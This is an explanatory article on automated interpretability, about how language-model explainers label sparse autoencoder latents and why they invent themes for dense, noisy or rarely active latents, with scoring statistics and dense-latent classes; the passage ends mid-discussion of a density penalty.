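# Invented themes in automatic labels for dense, noisy and rarely active latents

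## How latents are labelled and scored

Automated interpretability methods use one language model to write short descriptions of the internal units of another. A researcher collects snippets of text on which a unit is active and gives them to the describing model, which returns a phrase such as "legal terms in contracts". People then use the phrase as the unit's name when they search for units, compare models or try to change a model's behaviour. However, the describing model can return an equally plausible phrase when the snippets have nothing in common.

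### What a latent is

While a language model processes text, each of its layers holds a vector of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The single entries of such a vector make poor units to describe. Models represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, and so a single entry, or neuron, is active in many unrelated contexts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, write its two halves as

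$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x) - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{\phi}(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the activation vector at token $x$, training sets the values of $W$, $b_e$, $b_d$ and $d_i$, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each $i$ from 1 to $m$ indexes one latent. The value $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly latent $i$ is active on the token, and $d_i$ is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\phi}(x)$. Training brings the reconstruction close to the original while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero. Researchers hope that each latent will then match one thing a person could name, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

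In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) worked with SAEs of about 131,000 latents for each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, or about 5.5 million latents in total. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) note in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that the largest SAE Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had around 34 million latents for a single layer. A person who spent one minute on each latent would need about 2,200 hours, more than a working year, to label the SAE for a single Gemma layer.

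### From snippets to a label

Today's procedure derives from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) recounts the steps. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, the team gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest single activations, formatted as a column of tokens, each followed by its activation, and GPT-4 wrote a short description. GPT-4 then used that description to predict the neuron's activations on excerpts that had not been used to write it. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

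The team labelled and scored all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the same title that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

Other groups soon applied the loop to SAE latents, which were so numerous that cost became the obstacle. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated in the blog post *Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder features* that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline and an open model, Llama 3.1. Paulo and colleagues describe the fuller version of that pipeline, which works as follows.

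1. Collect activations. The researchers run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and the SAE, in passages of 256 tokens, and store where each latent is active and how strongly.
2. Choose examples. For each latent they pick 40 activating examples, snippets of 32 tokens that contain at least one active token.
3. Mark the active tokens. Delimiters surround them in the text, and a list of their strengths follows each snippet.
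4. Ask for a label. The explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B, reads the 40 snippets and writes one concise description of what they share (the wording of this request has effects of its own).
5. Test the label. The scorer, again a language model, gets the label and fresh snippets, and predicts where the latent is active.

The second step leaves the most room for choice. A researcher can show the explainer only the snippets with the strongest activations, as OpenAI did, or sample across the whole range of strengths. For one latent in layer 8 of Gemma, the explainer given the strongest snippets described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given the wider sample, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television heroine Buffy. When the scorer had to pick out snippets that activate the latent, 93% of its answers were right with the second label, against 74% with the first. Over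 several hundred latents the gap was far smaller, with medians of 74% and 72%. The strongest snippets produce narrow, specific labels, while wider samples produce labels that cover more of a latent's activity but are sometimes vague.

### Three scores and their chance levels

Simulation is the oldest way to score a label. The scorer reads the label and predicts an activation $s_t$ for each token $t$ of a text. With $a_t$ for the true activation, and bars for means, the simulation score is the Pearson correlation

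$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}} ,$$

which runs from −1 to 1. A label with no information about the latent leaves predictions and truth unrelated, so chance is 0. Paulo and colleagues checked this with labels assigned at random and found a median of −0.02, against 0.29 for the labels that Llama 70B wrote. Random text seldom contains a given unit's activity, and for this reason the OpenAI team also scored its descriptions on a mixture of the strongest excerpts and random ones, a practice that Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain. Simulation is also expensive. For 100 snippets it takes about 105,000 input tokens in its cheaper form, where the two newer scores take under 20,000.

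In detection, the scorer receives the label and five shuffled snippets, and decides for each snippet whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, each snippet has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In EleutherAI's original design, the latent is active in every fuzzing snippet. Five out of seven snippets have the active tokens marked, and the other two have randomly chosen inactive tokens marked.

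For both scores EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy. If $TP$ and $FN$ count the positive items that the scorer gets right and wrong, and $TN$ and $FP$ do the same for the negative items, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

A positive item is a snippet that activates the latent in detection, and a correctly marked snippet in fuzzing. Averaging the accuracies on positive and negative items matters because EleutherAI used 50 positive and 20 negative items per latent. A scorer that always answered yes would be right on 71% of them, but its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 activating and 100 non-activating snippets, so balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

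Random labels had a median score of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing, while the explainer's labels had medians of 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. Scores for individual latents vary widely around these medians. A quarter of the random labels scored 0.58 or more on detection, so a score of 0.55 for one latent is very little evidence that its label is right. A label is unsupported if it names a theme but predicts the latent's activity on fresh snippets no better than chance.

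Detection and fuzzing can also disagree about the same label. For another latent in layer 8 the explainer wrote "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which earned 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. With the tokens marked, the scorer could see that "is" and "is needed" fitted. Without marks it had to guess which of many ordinary sentences the latent responds to, and the label was too vague to help. (Both scores have further faults, which can let an unsupported label through.)

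Most people still use the 2023 loop with the 2024 scoring methods, which take less compute. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues wrote in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026) that this loop underlies most evaluations of SAE interpretability. EleutherAI's code is now in a library called Delphi, which *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) used to write several candidate labels per latent and keep the one with the best score. For SAEs on diffusion language models, *DLM-Scope* (2026) followed the protocol of Paulo and colleagues, with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as both explainer and scorer.

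The measures vary more between papers than the loop does. Van der Ben's group reports detection as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating snippet gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one. AUC and balanced accuracy both have a chance level of 0.5, but a score of 0.7 on one is not equivalent to 0.7 on the other. Zhang and Wang keep the explainer but have the scorer rank three snippets by activation strength, which a random guess gets right one time in six.

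### Dense, noisy and rarely active latents

Some latents suit this procedure badly. The snippets below are made up, with active tokens in bold.

The density of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. In the Gemma dictionaries of 131,000 latents, between 30 and 66 latents are active on an average token, so the average density is between 0.02% and 0.05%. A dense latent is active on a large share of tokens, commonly more than 10%, which is at least 200 times the average in these dictionaries.

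- the committee **met on** Tuesday **and** agreed
- add **the** onions, **then** stir **for** a minute
- **if** the value **is** zero, return **the** default

An explainer might produce the label "function words and verbs that connect the parts of a statement or instruction", which fits the snippets but also nearly any other English text.

A latent is noisy if a careful reader finds no common pattern in its activating examples. A latent can be noisy without being dense, for example if it is active on only one token in five thousand.

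- the ferry leaves at **nine**
- a **brittle** alloy of tin and lead
- she had **already** signed the lease
- see **Appendix** C for the wiring

Here the label might be "words that supply specific detail in factual or practical statements". The definition depends on human judgement, so a more patient reader may find a pattern that the previous reader missed.

A rarely active latent has so few activating examples that a label can hardly be tested, and a dead latent has none. Suppose a whole corpus yields two:

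- keeper of the **lighthouse** until 1931
- the **lighthouse** at Skagen, repainted that spring

The label "lighthouses and maritime history" may well be right, but so may "the word lighthouse" or "coastal landmarks", and there are no unused snippets left for deciding between them.

The number of latents that count as rarely active depends on the corpus and the cut-off. With the web text that Paulo and colleagues used, an average of 30% of the latents in each large Gemma dictionary were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. On the Pile, a corpus closer to the SAEs' training text, the shares fell to 15% and 1%. *DLM-Scope* discards latents with fewer than 15 estimated activations in 5 million tokens. Van der Ben and colleagues, who worked with much smaller samples of text, excluded 51% of their latents on the model Apertus-8B when they required ten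 activating examples for each.

Labels are hard to test for latents that are active very rarely or almost everywhere. Zhang and Wang discuss a latent that is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A test set drawn at random from the corpus will probably contain no activating snippets for it, and any label then scores perfectly if the scorer always answers "inactive". For a latent that is active almost everywhere, there are too few inactive snippets to show that a label is too broad. Deliberately sampling activating snippets, as in the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, solves the problem for rare latents only when enough such snippets exist.

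A latent can have several clear senses. Zhang and Wang give the example of one that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. A good label for such a latent could list its senses, which isn't possible for a noisy latent because it has no clear senses.

### No pattern, a hidden pattern, a missed pattern

Lee and colleagues attribute OpenAI's low scores partly to neurons that have no simple function and partly to the method failing to find functions that exist. For latents, it helps to separate three possible causes of a low score. The latent may have no pattern, the examples may not show its pattern, or the explainer may have missed a pattern that the examples do show. The explainer can write an unsupported label in any of these cases, and the low score doesn't show which one occurred.

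In Pythia, a small open model, EleutherAI found a latent that would have looked like noise from its snippets alone. It was active on dense sets of unrelated tokens, and the explainer's working notes recorded only function words and punctuation. The researchers had also given the explainer a list of the tokens that the latent makes the model more likely to produce next: "her", "she", "herself" and their variants. With that list, the explainer corrected itself. Short snippets can also hide a pattern, and Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token examples to work poorly for latents that respond to longer stretches of text.

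A latent in layer 32 of Gemma is a more borderline case. From snippets sampled across all activation strengths, the explainer produced a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words of possession, which scored 0.54 on detection. From the strongest snippets, it produced a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, so the latent plainly had a pattern. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wide sample confused the explainer, but the sample itself could also be at fault, since weak activations tend to have less to do with a latent's main meaning.

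Jedryszek and Crook (2026) study a model of protein structure in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. They ask separately whether a latent is coherent, whether anyone can describe it, and whether the description predicts anything. They assess coherence with an intruder test, which checks whether the activating examples share a recognisable pattern before any label exists. If a latent passes but its label fails, the explainer is the likely cause. If the latent does not pass, it may have no pattern or a hidden one, and the examples alone are not enough to tell which. The result also depends on the judge's biases. Their judge, a language model, heavily favoured examples that shared the same amino acid.

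## Why an explainer finds a theme in unrelated examples

Apophenia is the perception of a pattern in random material, such as a face in a water stain. Applied to an explainer, the word describes only the output, which is usually a theme even when the snippets have nothing in common. Several causes contribute to this, some of which researchers have observed directly in explainers and others of which they have measured only in people or in models doing a different task.

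### Prompts that presuppose a pattern

OpenAI's prompt from 2023 opens with the claim that "each neuron looks for some particular thing in a short document". GPT-4 had to summarise that thing in a single sentence, completing an answer that began "this neuron activates for" after the excerpts. "Nothing in particular" would complete the sentence, but it would contradict the opening claim, and OpenAI's instructions don't include it as an option. Neuronpedia, a public website where people look up latents and their labels, still uses OpenAI's default version of the prompt in *oai_token-act-pair*, one of its several labelling methods.

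The prompt for EleutherAI's Delphi library, which Paulo and colleagues print in full, is a little more open. It requires an interpretation of the text that "thoroughly encapsulates possible patterns found in it". One line almost allows the explainer to give no label: "If the examples are uninformative, you don't need to mention them." But this most naturally means that the explainer may skip individual snippets that don't help. Every answer must still end with an interpretation in a fixed format, so the explainer would have to write a label even if all 40 snippets were uninformative.

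Paulo and colleagues expected some latents to have no simple description. Their explainer labels these latents anyway, and they relied on a poor score to expose the problem. This works only if people see the score next to the label and the score is always low for such latents. One of their scoring methods uses the stock description "Various unrelated sentences" as a point of comparison, but the explainer's instructions don't include that phrase as a possible answer.

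Delphi also has an optional version in which the explainer reasons step by step before it answers. Here the explainer is instructed to search the marked words for patterns "if there are any", a phrase EleutherAI had already used in 2024, but the worked example that follows encourages it to find one anyway. The example has three snippets with idioms, including "over the moon" and "till the cows come home". The sample reasoning begins with the observation that the surrounding words have nothing in common. Next comes a check for missed patterns, with the answer "Yes, I missed one", namely that all three snippets convey positive sentiment. The final label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". An explainer that imitates this example will add a theme on its second look. Such themes easily arise by chance: if half of all snippets sound positive, three random snippets will all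 sound positive one time in eight.

EleutherAI found that step-by-step reasoning led the explainer to focus on irrelevant details and write vague labels. Paulo and colleagues later measured almost no effect on scores: the median detection score was 0.73 with reasoning and 0.74 without. They left reasoning out of their main experiments to save compute. Neither comparison used examples known to lack a pattern, so neither shows whether reasoning produces more invented themes.

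Neuronpedia's own methods push the explainer harder toward a specific answer. The site describes its *np_max-act* method as one that "forces concise explanations". For one latent, Neuronpedia displays the explainer's working notes in place of a label. The ten most strongly activating tokens were "Lookout", "alan", "something", "locked" (four times), "time" (twice) and "DIAG". In the notes, the explainer repeats its rules: write 3 to 20 words, be specific, find patterns instead of listing tokens, and avoid phrases such as "words related to". None of these rules covers a list without a pattern. The explainer writes that the tokens are diverse, tries several formulas, calls one too abstract, and is still reconsidering when the text breaks off. In the notes for another latent, the explainer also returned to the rule about finding patterns when it had not settled on an answer.

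There is a good reason to press the explainer for a pattern, though. In an example from Neuronpedia, OpenAI's prompt had produced a mix of locations, political words and code for one unit. A newer method, which also gives the explainer the next tokens the unit promotes and instructs it to find a pattern in them, produced the label "cities". Most of the gain probably came from the extra information, but an explainer that readily stopped looking for a pattern might still have described the mixture. Measuring the effect of the wording requires changing the wording alone. Researchers have tested prompts that permit abstention, which a later section covers.

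### Few snippets and many possible themes

A neutral prompt would still leave a statistical problem. Suppose that an explainer can choose among 1,000 themes, such as "text about travel" or "words that express a quantity", and that each theme is true of 30% of all snippets. The explainer reads 10 snippets that someone has picked at random. For any one theme, the chance that it fits at least 8 of them is

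$$P(X \ge 8) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.3^{k}\, 0.7^{10-k} \approx 0.0016 .$$

Any one theme is unlikely to fit, but there are 1,000 themes, so about 1.6 of them should fit by luck. If the themes are independent, the chance that at least one fits is about 80%. The explainer reads the snippets before it proposes a theme, so it can pick one that fits.

Such a theme doesn't predict which fresh snippets activate the latent. It fits 30% of the snippets that do and 30% of those that don't, so a scorer that follows the label answers "active" for 30% of each group. The scorer is right on 30% of the activating snippets and 70% of the others, which gives a balanced accuracy of (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5, or chance.

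The number of themes that fit by chance falls quickly as the explainer reads more snippets. In the table, a theme must still fit 80% of the snippets.

| Snippets | Theme must fit | Chance for one theme | Lucky themes expected among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.031 | 31 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.0016 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.0000056 | 0.0056 |
| 40 | 32 | $9 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.00000009 |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows how many themes an explainer can draw on, real themes overlap, and few apply to exactly 30% of snippets. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on these details.

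OpenAI's five excerpts per neuron correspond to the top row. Prompts at the time had little room for more. Lee and colleagues measured OpenAI's column layout at an average of 2,338 tokens per request, and most of the models they used had a limit of about 4,096. Their own shortest layouts took under 1,000 tokens, which would have left room for more excerpts. For models limited to about 2,000 tokens, OpenAI's code sends only two excerpts, and 90 of the 1,000 themes would fit both by chance.

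An explainer can also join two themes with "or", so the problem can persist even with Delphi's 40 snippets (the bottom row), where it seems to disappear for single themes. If two independent themes are each true of 30% of snippets, then 1 − 0.7² = 51% of snippets fit at least one of them. A set of 1,000 themes makes 499,500 pairs, and about 74 of these should fit at least 32 of 40 random snippets. Banning "or" would not be a good remedy, because labels that use it are common in practice and are correct for a latent with several clear senses.

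The examples of a real latent may also be less varied than a random draw. Neuronpedia's ten tokens above included only six different words, and the repeats of "locked" came from the same passage. Ten such examples carry less information than ten independent ones, so more themes will fit them by chance.

Paulo and colleagues found that giving real explainers more snippets raised scores slightly, up to a point after which adding more made little difference. Their test averaged over latents with and without a pattern, so it doesn't isolate invented themes. Random-example baselines, in which the explainer reads snippets drawn at random, match the calculation more closely, and a later section reports their results.

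In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed two annotators random sets of ten sentences. Both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the sets, and only one did in another 38%. On average, an annotator saw a pattern in about a third of the sets (14% plus half of 38%). The annotators could answer that there was no pattern, but most explainers can't. If such an explainer reads the sets as a person would, it has to name a theme even for the two thirds in which it finds none.

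### Labels broad enough to fit anything

Using more snippets helps rule out narrow themes that fit by luck, but it does little to rule out a label that is true of nearly all text. A theme that is true of 90% of snippets will fit at least 32 of 40 random ones 98% of the time. The label "function words in narrative text" is nearly that broad, because almost every English sentence contains function words and much text is narrative in a loose sense.

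The usual prompts make overly broad labels attractive because they show the explainer only snippets on which the latent is active. A label that fits every snippet in the corpus therefore looks as good as one that fits only the 40 shown. The only evidence against the broader label is the unmarked tokens inside the snippets. If one "the" is marked and two others in the same snippet are not, "function words" can't fully explain the activations, but the explainer has to notice this.

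Explainers have produced broad labels since the method was introduced. The contributions list in OpenAI's 2023 paper credits Leo Gao with first noticing that explanations were "overly broad". Paulo and colleagues report a label, for a latent in layer 16 of Gemma, that begins "Verbs, prepositions, and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate direction, movement, or progression". The label's simulation score was 0.04, which is close to chance. In one passage, the latent was active in the phrase "to close down", but the scorer picked "waited" and a different "to", which fit the label just as well.

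The same label scored much higher, 0.74 against a chance level of 0.5, on a measure that compares its meaning with that of whole snippets. Most of the activating snippets mentioned motion, so the latent had a pattern. The explainer had found part of it but added wording that fits many other words. A broad label is therefore weak evidence that a latent lacks a pattern, because the explainer may have described a real one too broadly.

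Some explanations fit any text. In the Neuronpedia notes, the explainer settled for a while on "a key word followed by its expected continuation", which describes any two neighbouring words in a normal sentence. Neuronpedia's rule against "words related to" tries to exclude answers like this. But when the latent has no pattern and the prompt doesn't allow the explainer to report that, the rule may leave it with little to offer except a specific theme that fits by luck. This is an inference from the rules, and it would be easy to test by giving the explainer random snippets with and without the ban on vague wording.

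### Questions without an answer

Language models tend to answer even when no answer exists, and explainers are language models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets with questions that call for abstention because they have no known answer, leave out necessary details, rest on a false premise, are subjective or depend on outdated information. The models often answered anyway, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the drop extended to mathematics and science, the fields in which developers explicitly train these models to reason.

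Asking an explainer to label a latent that has no pattern is most like asking it a question with a false premise, because the request assumes that the 40 snippets share something. If results on false-premise questions carry over to labelling, a stronger explainer won't necessarily invent fewer themes, and a reasoning model might invent more.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had an internal representation of whether a problem was solvable, but often didn't explicitly refuse to answer when it wasn't. The Neuronpedia notes look similar, since the explainer wrote that the tokens were diverse and then kept searching. The resemblance is only suggestive, because written notes don't measure a model's internal state.

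These benchmarks are only indirect evidence about explainers. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may abstain more often. The tasks also differ. Most benchmark questions require a model to either answer or decline, but an explainer can also give a vague label that commits it to little. An explainer could therefore be better at recognising that there is no pattern than its labels suggest.

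Some tests of explainers have not included cases with no theme to find. OpenAI built a set of "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with a known meaning, and Lee and colleagues used 19 of them to compare prompts. Every puzzle has a solution, so an explainer could solve all 19 and still invent a theme for every latent that has none.

### Themes that belong to the corpus

A label can also describe the dataset more than the latent. The best-known demonstration predates automatic labelling by two years and used human readers. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Following the standard practice of the time, they collected the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for what those sentences had in common. For neuron 221, they found a clear theme in each of three datasets, but the theme was different each time. A researcher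 with only one of the datasets would have had no reason to doubt the theme they saw. Across the neurons examined, the annotators found about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the datasets, since any common corpus covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar content tend to have activations that lie close together, so the ten sentences farthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and to resemble each other. They will seem to share a theme even if the direction has no simple meaning. In a different corpus, the farthest sentences come from a different cluster, so the theme changes.

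A good score on held-out snippets protects against themes that fit by luck, but not against this kind of theme. Suppose a unit's strongest sentences are about dates in an encyclopaedia and about quantities in a cookbook. The label "dates" would predict the unit's strong activations on new encyclopaedia articles quite well, so it would count as supported as long as the test snippets came from the same source. It would fail only when someone tested it on recipes.

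The effect should matter for SAE latents too, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found it for linear combinations of neurons as well as for single neurons, and a latent's activation is computed from such a combination. But the effect may be smaller for latents if SAE training does give most of them a single meaning. Its size for latents when a language model reads the examples is unknown and can't be inferred from the BERT results.

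Paulo and colleagues repeated their labelling with the Pile in place of their usual web text, and the median detection score barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.76. Similar scores don't show that a given latent got the same label from both corpora. A latent that behaved like neuron 221 could get a different theme from each corpus, and each label could still score well on its own corpus. Writing a label from one corpus and scoring it on the other would test this directly.

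## Dense latents and the vague labels they attract

The calculation with lucky themes assumed that the explainer received random snippets. Nobody deliberately labels a real latent from random snippets, but the usual procedure comes close to doing so when the latent is dense.

### When nearly every snippet activates the latent

Suppose a latent is active on each token with probability $p$, independently of the other tokens. A window of 32 tokens then contains no activation with probability $(1-p)^{32}$. The last column of the table applies this formula to the 312,500 windows in a corpus of 10 million tokens, the size that Paulo and colleagues used.

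| Density | Active tokens per window | Windows without activation | Number in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 97% | 303,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 72% | 227,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.4% | 10,700 |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.08% | 250 |
| 0.3 | 9.6 | 0.001% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.00000002% | practically none |

At a density of 0.001, only 3% of windows in the corpus activate the latent, so whatever they share is good evidence about it. At 0.1, about 39 of any 40 windows activate the latent, so their topics and style reveal almost nothing about it, and only the marks are informative. Forty windows contain roughly 130 marked tokens and 1,150 unmarked ones, and a reader who compared the two groups carefully might notice that the marked ones are mostly nouns. The task in the prompt, however, is to find what the snippets have in common, which is only that they are all English text.

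Detection also works poorly, because the usual 100 inactive snippets per latent are hard to find. At a density of 0.3, the whole corpus would contain about three. Those few are also unusual. If a latent is active on nouns, an inactive snippet has 32 tokens in a row without a noun, so it may well be a column of figures. Any label that fits ordinary prose could then score well, even if it is wrong. If the researcher instead draws the "inactive" snippets at random without checking them, 97% of them will activate a latent with a density of 0.1, and a perfect label will score only (1 + 0.034)/2 ≈ 0.52.

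Fuzzing works better for dense latents because it compares tokens within a snippet. Even at a density of 0.5, half of the tokens are inactive and can be used for deliberately wrong marks. Fuzzing fails only when almost every token is active. In an extreme case, Zhang and Wang found that 10.18% of the latents in an SAE trained on Pythia were active on more than 90% of tokens. For these latents, a 32-token window contains, on average, about three inactive tokens or fewer.

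But real activations aren't independent. Some dense latents stay active for a long stretch of text and then stop, which leaves more empty windows than the table shows. A latent with a density of 0.5 that switched on and off only between documents would leave half of all windows empty. Detection would then have plenty of inactive snippets, but the label could still be wrong for a different reason, as one of the classes below shows.

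### Six classes of dense latent

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied what dense latents do by measuring them directly, without relying on an explainer's labels. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a smaller relative of the 9B model, and Google's published SAEs for it, which have about 16,000 latents per layer. They used the usual threshold for a dense latent, which is activation on 10% of tokens.

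Before asking what dense latents do, the researchers tested whether training alone produces them. They trained an SAE on layer 25, the last layer, then erased the part of the model's activations that lay along the directions of its dense latents and trained a new SAE on the remainder. If training alone produced dense latents, new ones should have formed, but virtually none did. As a control, the researchers erased the directions of an equal number of latents that were not dense, and the resulting SAE had far more dense latents. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents settled early in training and did not change with longer training.

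This experiment shows that the cause is in the activations, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses these directions. An SAE that turned any direction with a lot of variation into dense latents would give the same result, because erasing the direction also erases the variation.

Most dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. For each latent $i$, with encoder weights $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, Sun and colleagues computed

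$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i} \; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j).$$

If both cosines are near −1, their product is near 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score near 1, but the researchers checked for such duplicates and found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. So the SAE typically uses two latents to represent a single line through the activation space, one for each direction.

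The researchers then sorted the dense latents with one automatic test per class.

| Class | Test | Where the class occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the input | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10; position in the input at all depths |
| Context-binding | When steering changes which of two topics a continuation resembles, the change goes the intended way more than 75% of the time | Middle layers |
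| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in ten directions that barely affect the next-token scores | 40% of dense latents in the last layer |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, begin with the same character | 20% of dense latents in the last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75 | Early layers |
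| PCA | Cosine above 0.75 with the direction in which activations vary most | Typically one pair per layer |

Together the classes cover less than half of the dense latents, though in the last layer two of them alone cover up to 60%. Sun and colleagues chose the cut-offs for illustration, and a few latents pass more than one test.

Snippets would mislead an explainer about several classes of dense latents. A position latent may depend on how far a token is from the start of the input, and a 32-token snippet cut from the middle of a passage doesn't show that distance. A latent that depends on position within a sentence is easier to identify, because the marked tokens would cluster near the beginnings of sentences.

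Alphabet latents relate to the model's prediction of the next token. Latent 15287 in the last layer is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. The marked words in its snippets are those that a word beginning with R might have followed, so they need not share a theme. A list of the affected tokens would show what they have in common, and some explainers now receive such lists.

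Nullspace latents are even harder to label. A language model's last step multiplies its activation vector by a matrix to give every possible next token a score. Some directions in the vector hardly change any score but account for much of the vector's length. The model rescales the vector just before this step, so a large component in one of these directions shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less certain. Sun and colleagues found a pair of latents whose combined activation closely followed the prediction's entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible tokens. Removing the information along the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but most of this effect disappeared when they held the rescaling fixed. A reader can't see from a text snippet how uncertain the prediction was. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so knowing that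 a latent belongs to this class isn't enough to determine what it does.

Meaningful-word latents are the exception, because their pattern is visible in the marks. An explainer that labels one of them with a topic has missed it. Still, whether a word is meaningful predicts when many of these latents activate with an AUC of only about 0.8, and narrower groups such as verbs gave worse predictions.

The classes also differ in how much they explain. A person can apply the description "tokens early in a sentence" to new text. "Aligned with the direction of greatest variation" describes the latents' geometry, and Sun and colleagues say they could not readily interpret the latents in that class.

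### Twenty labels for one latent

Sun and colleagues published 20 labels for one dense latent, number 7541 in layer 12, which they suspected was context-binding. For each label, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, five activating examples and asked for an explanation. The five examples came from a single text for ten of the labels and from different texts for the other ten. Three labels from each group show the difference.

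| Examples from one text | Examples from different texts |
|---|---|
| "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music" | "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts" |
| "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series" | "Describing a state of being in control, leading, or advancing" |
| "Trauma and its impact on mental health, particularly in children" | "References to negative or undesirable actions/events/concepts" |

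The usual loop samples from the whole corpus, so it produces labels like those on the right. Some are vague enough to fit almost any paragraph. Others, such as the one about being in control, are more specific and could easily be mistaken for a discovery. Someone who saw only one of the ten labels couldn't tell that a new sample of examples would have produced a different one.

The labels on the left are more precise, but precision alone is weak evidence. Five passages from an article about a band will probably produce a label about the band, whichever latent activated on them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of any latent may overfit the context in this way.

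They therefore tried steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. The model continued a text of at least 400 tokens three times: once normally, once steered toward latent 7541 and once steered toward its opposite, latent 2009. A judge model decided whether each continuation was closer to the passages where 7541 had been active or to those where 2009 had been. In one text, the two latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, they seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. The steered continuations moved toward the matching subject.

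The judge called 4% of cases unclear when it compared continuations with passages from the same text, and 71% when the passages came from other texts. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since a continuation about a casino is hard to compare with passages about other subjects. Still, the steering results fit the idea that the latent tracks whichever topic is active. Sun and colleagues compare such directions to registers, the slots in which a processor holds its current values, but they can't rule out a general property that is hard to put into words. If the register reading is right, "whichever of two topics is current in this text" would be a fair label. An explainer would not arrive at it from unrelated snippets, because each snippet shows only one value of the register.

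### Artefact or signal

Many researchers have regarded dense latents as a defect. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) describes latents as uninformative if they respond to many, possibly unrelated, patterns of tokens. It also shows that density depends on how the SAE is trained. Although every SAE compared had 32 latents active per token, the median latent was active on 0.24% of tokens in one type of SAE and 1.10% in another. The type with the lowest median had the most latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

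Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, tried to train dense latents away. They started from the observation that a common sparsity penalty charges only for the total number of activations. One latent with a density of 0.5 costs as much as ten with a density of 0.05, so nothing discourages the dense one if it improves the reconstruction. They added a term that grows with the square of the density. If $p_i$ is the density of latent $i$, the new penalty has the form

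$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength and $p_0$ the density at which the extra charge begins to dominate. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the single dense latent now costs 3.0 (in units of $\lambda$) and the ten sparser ones cost 0.75 together.

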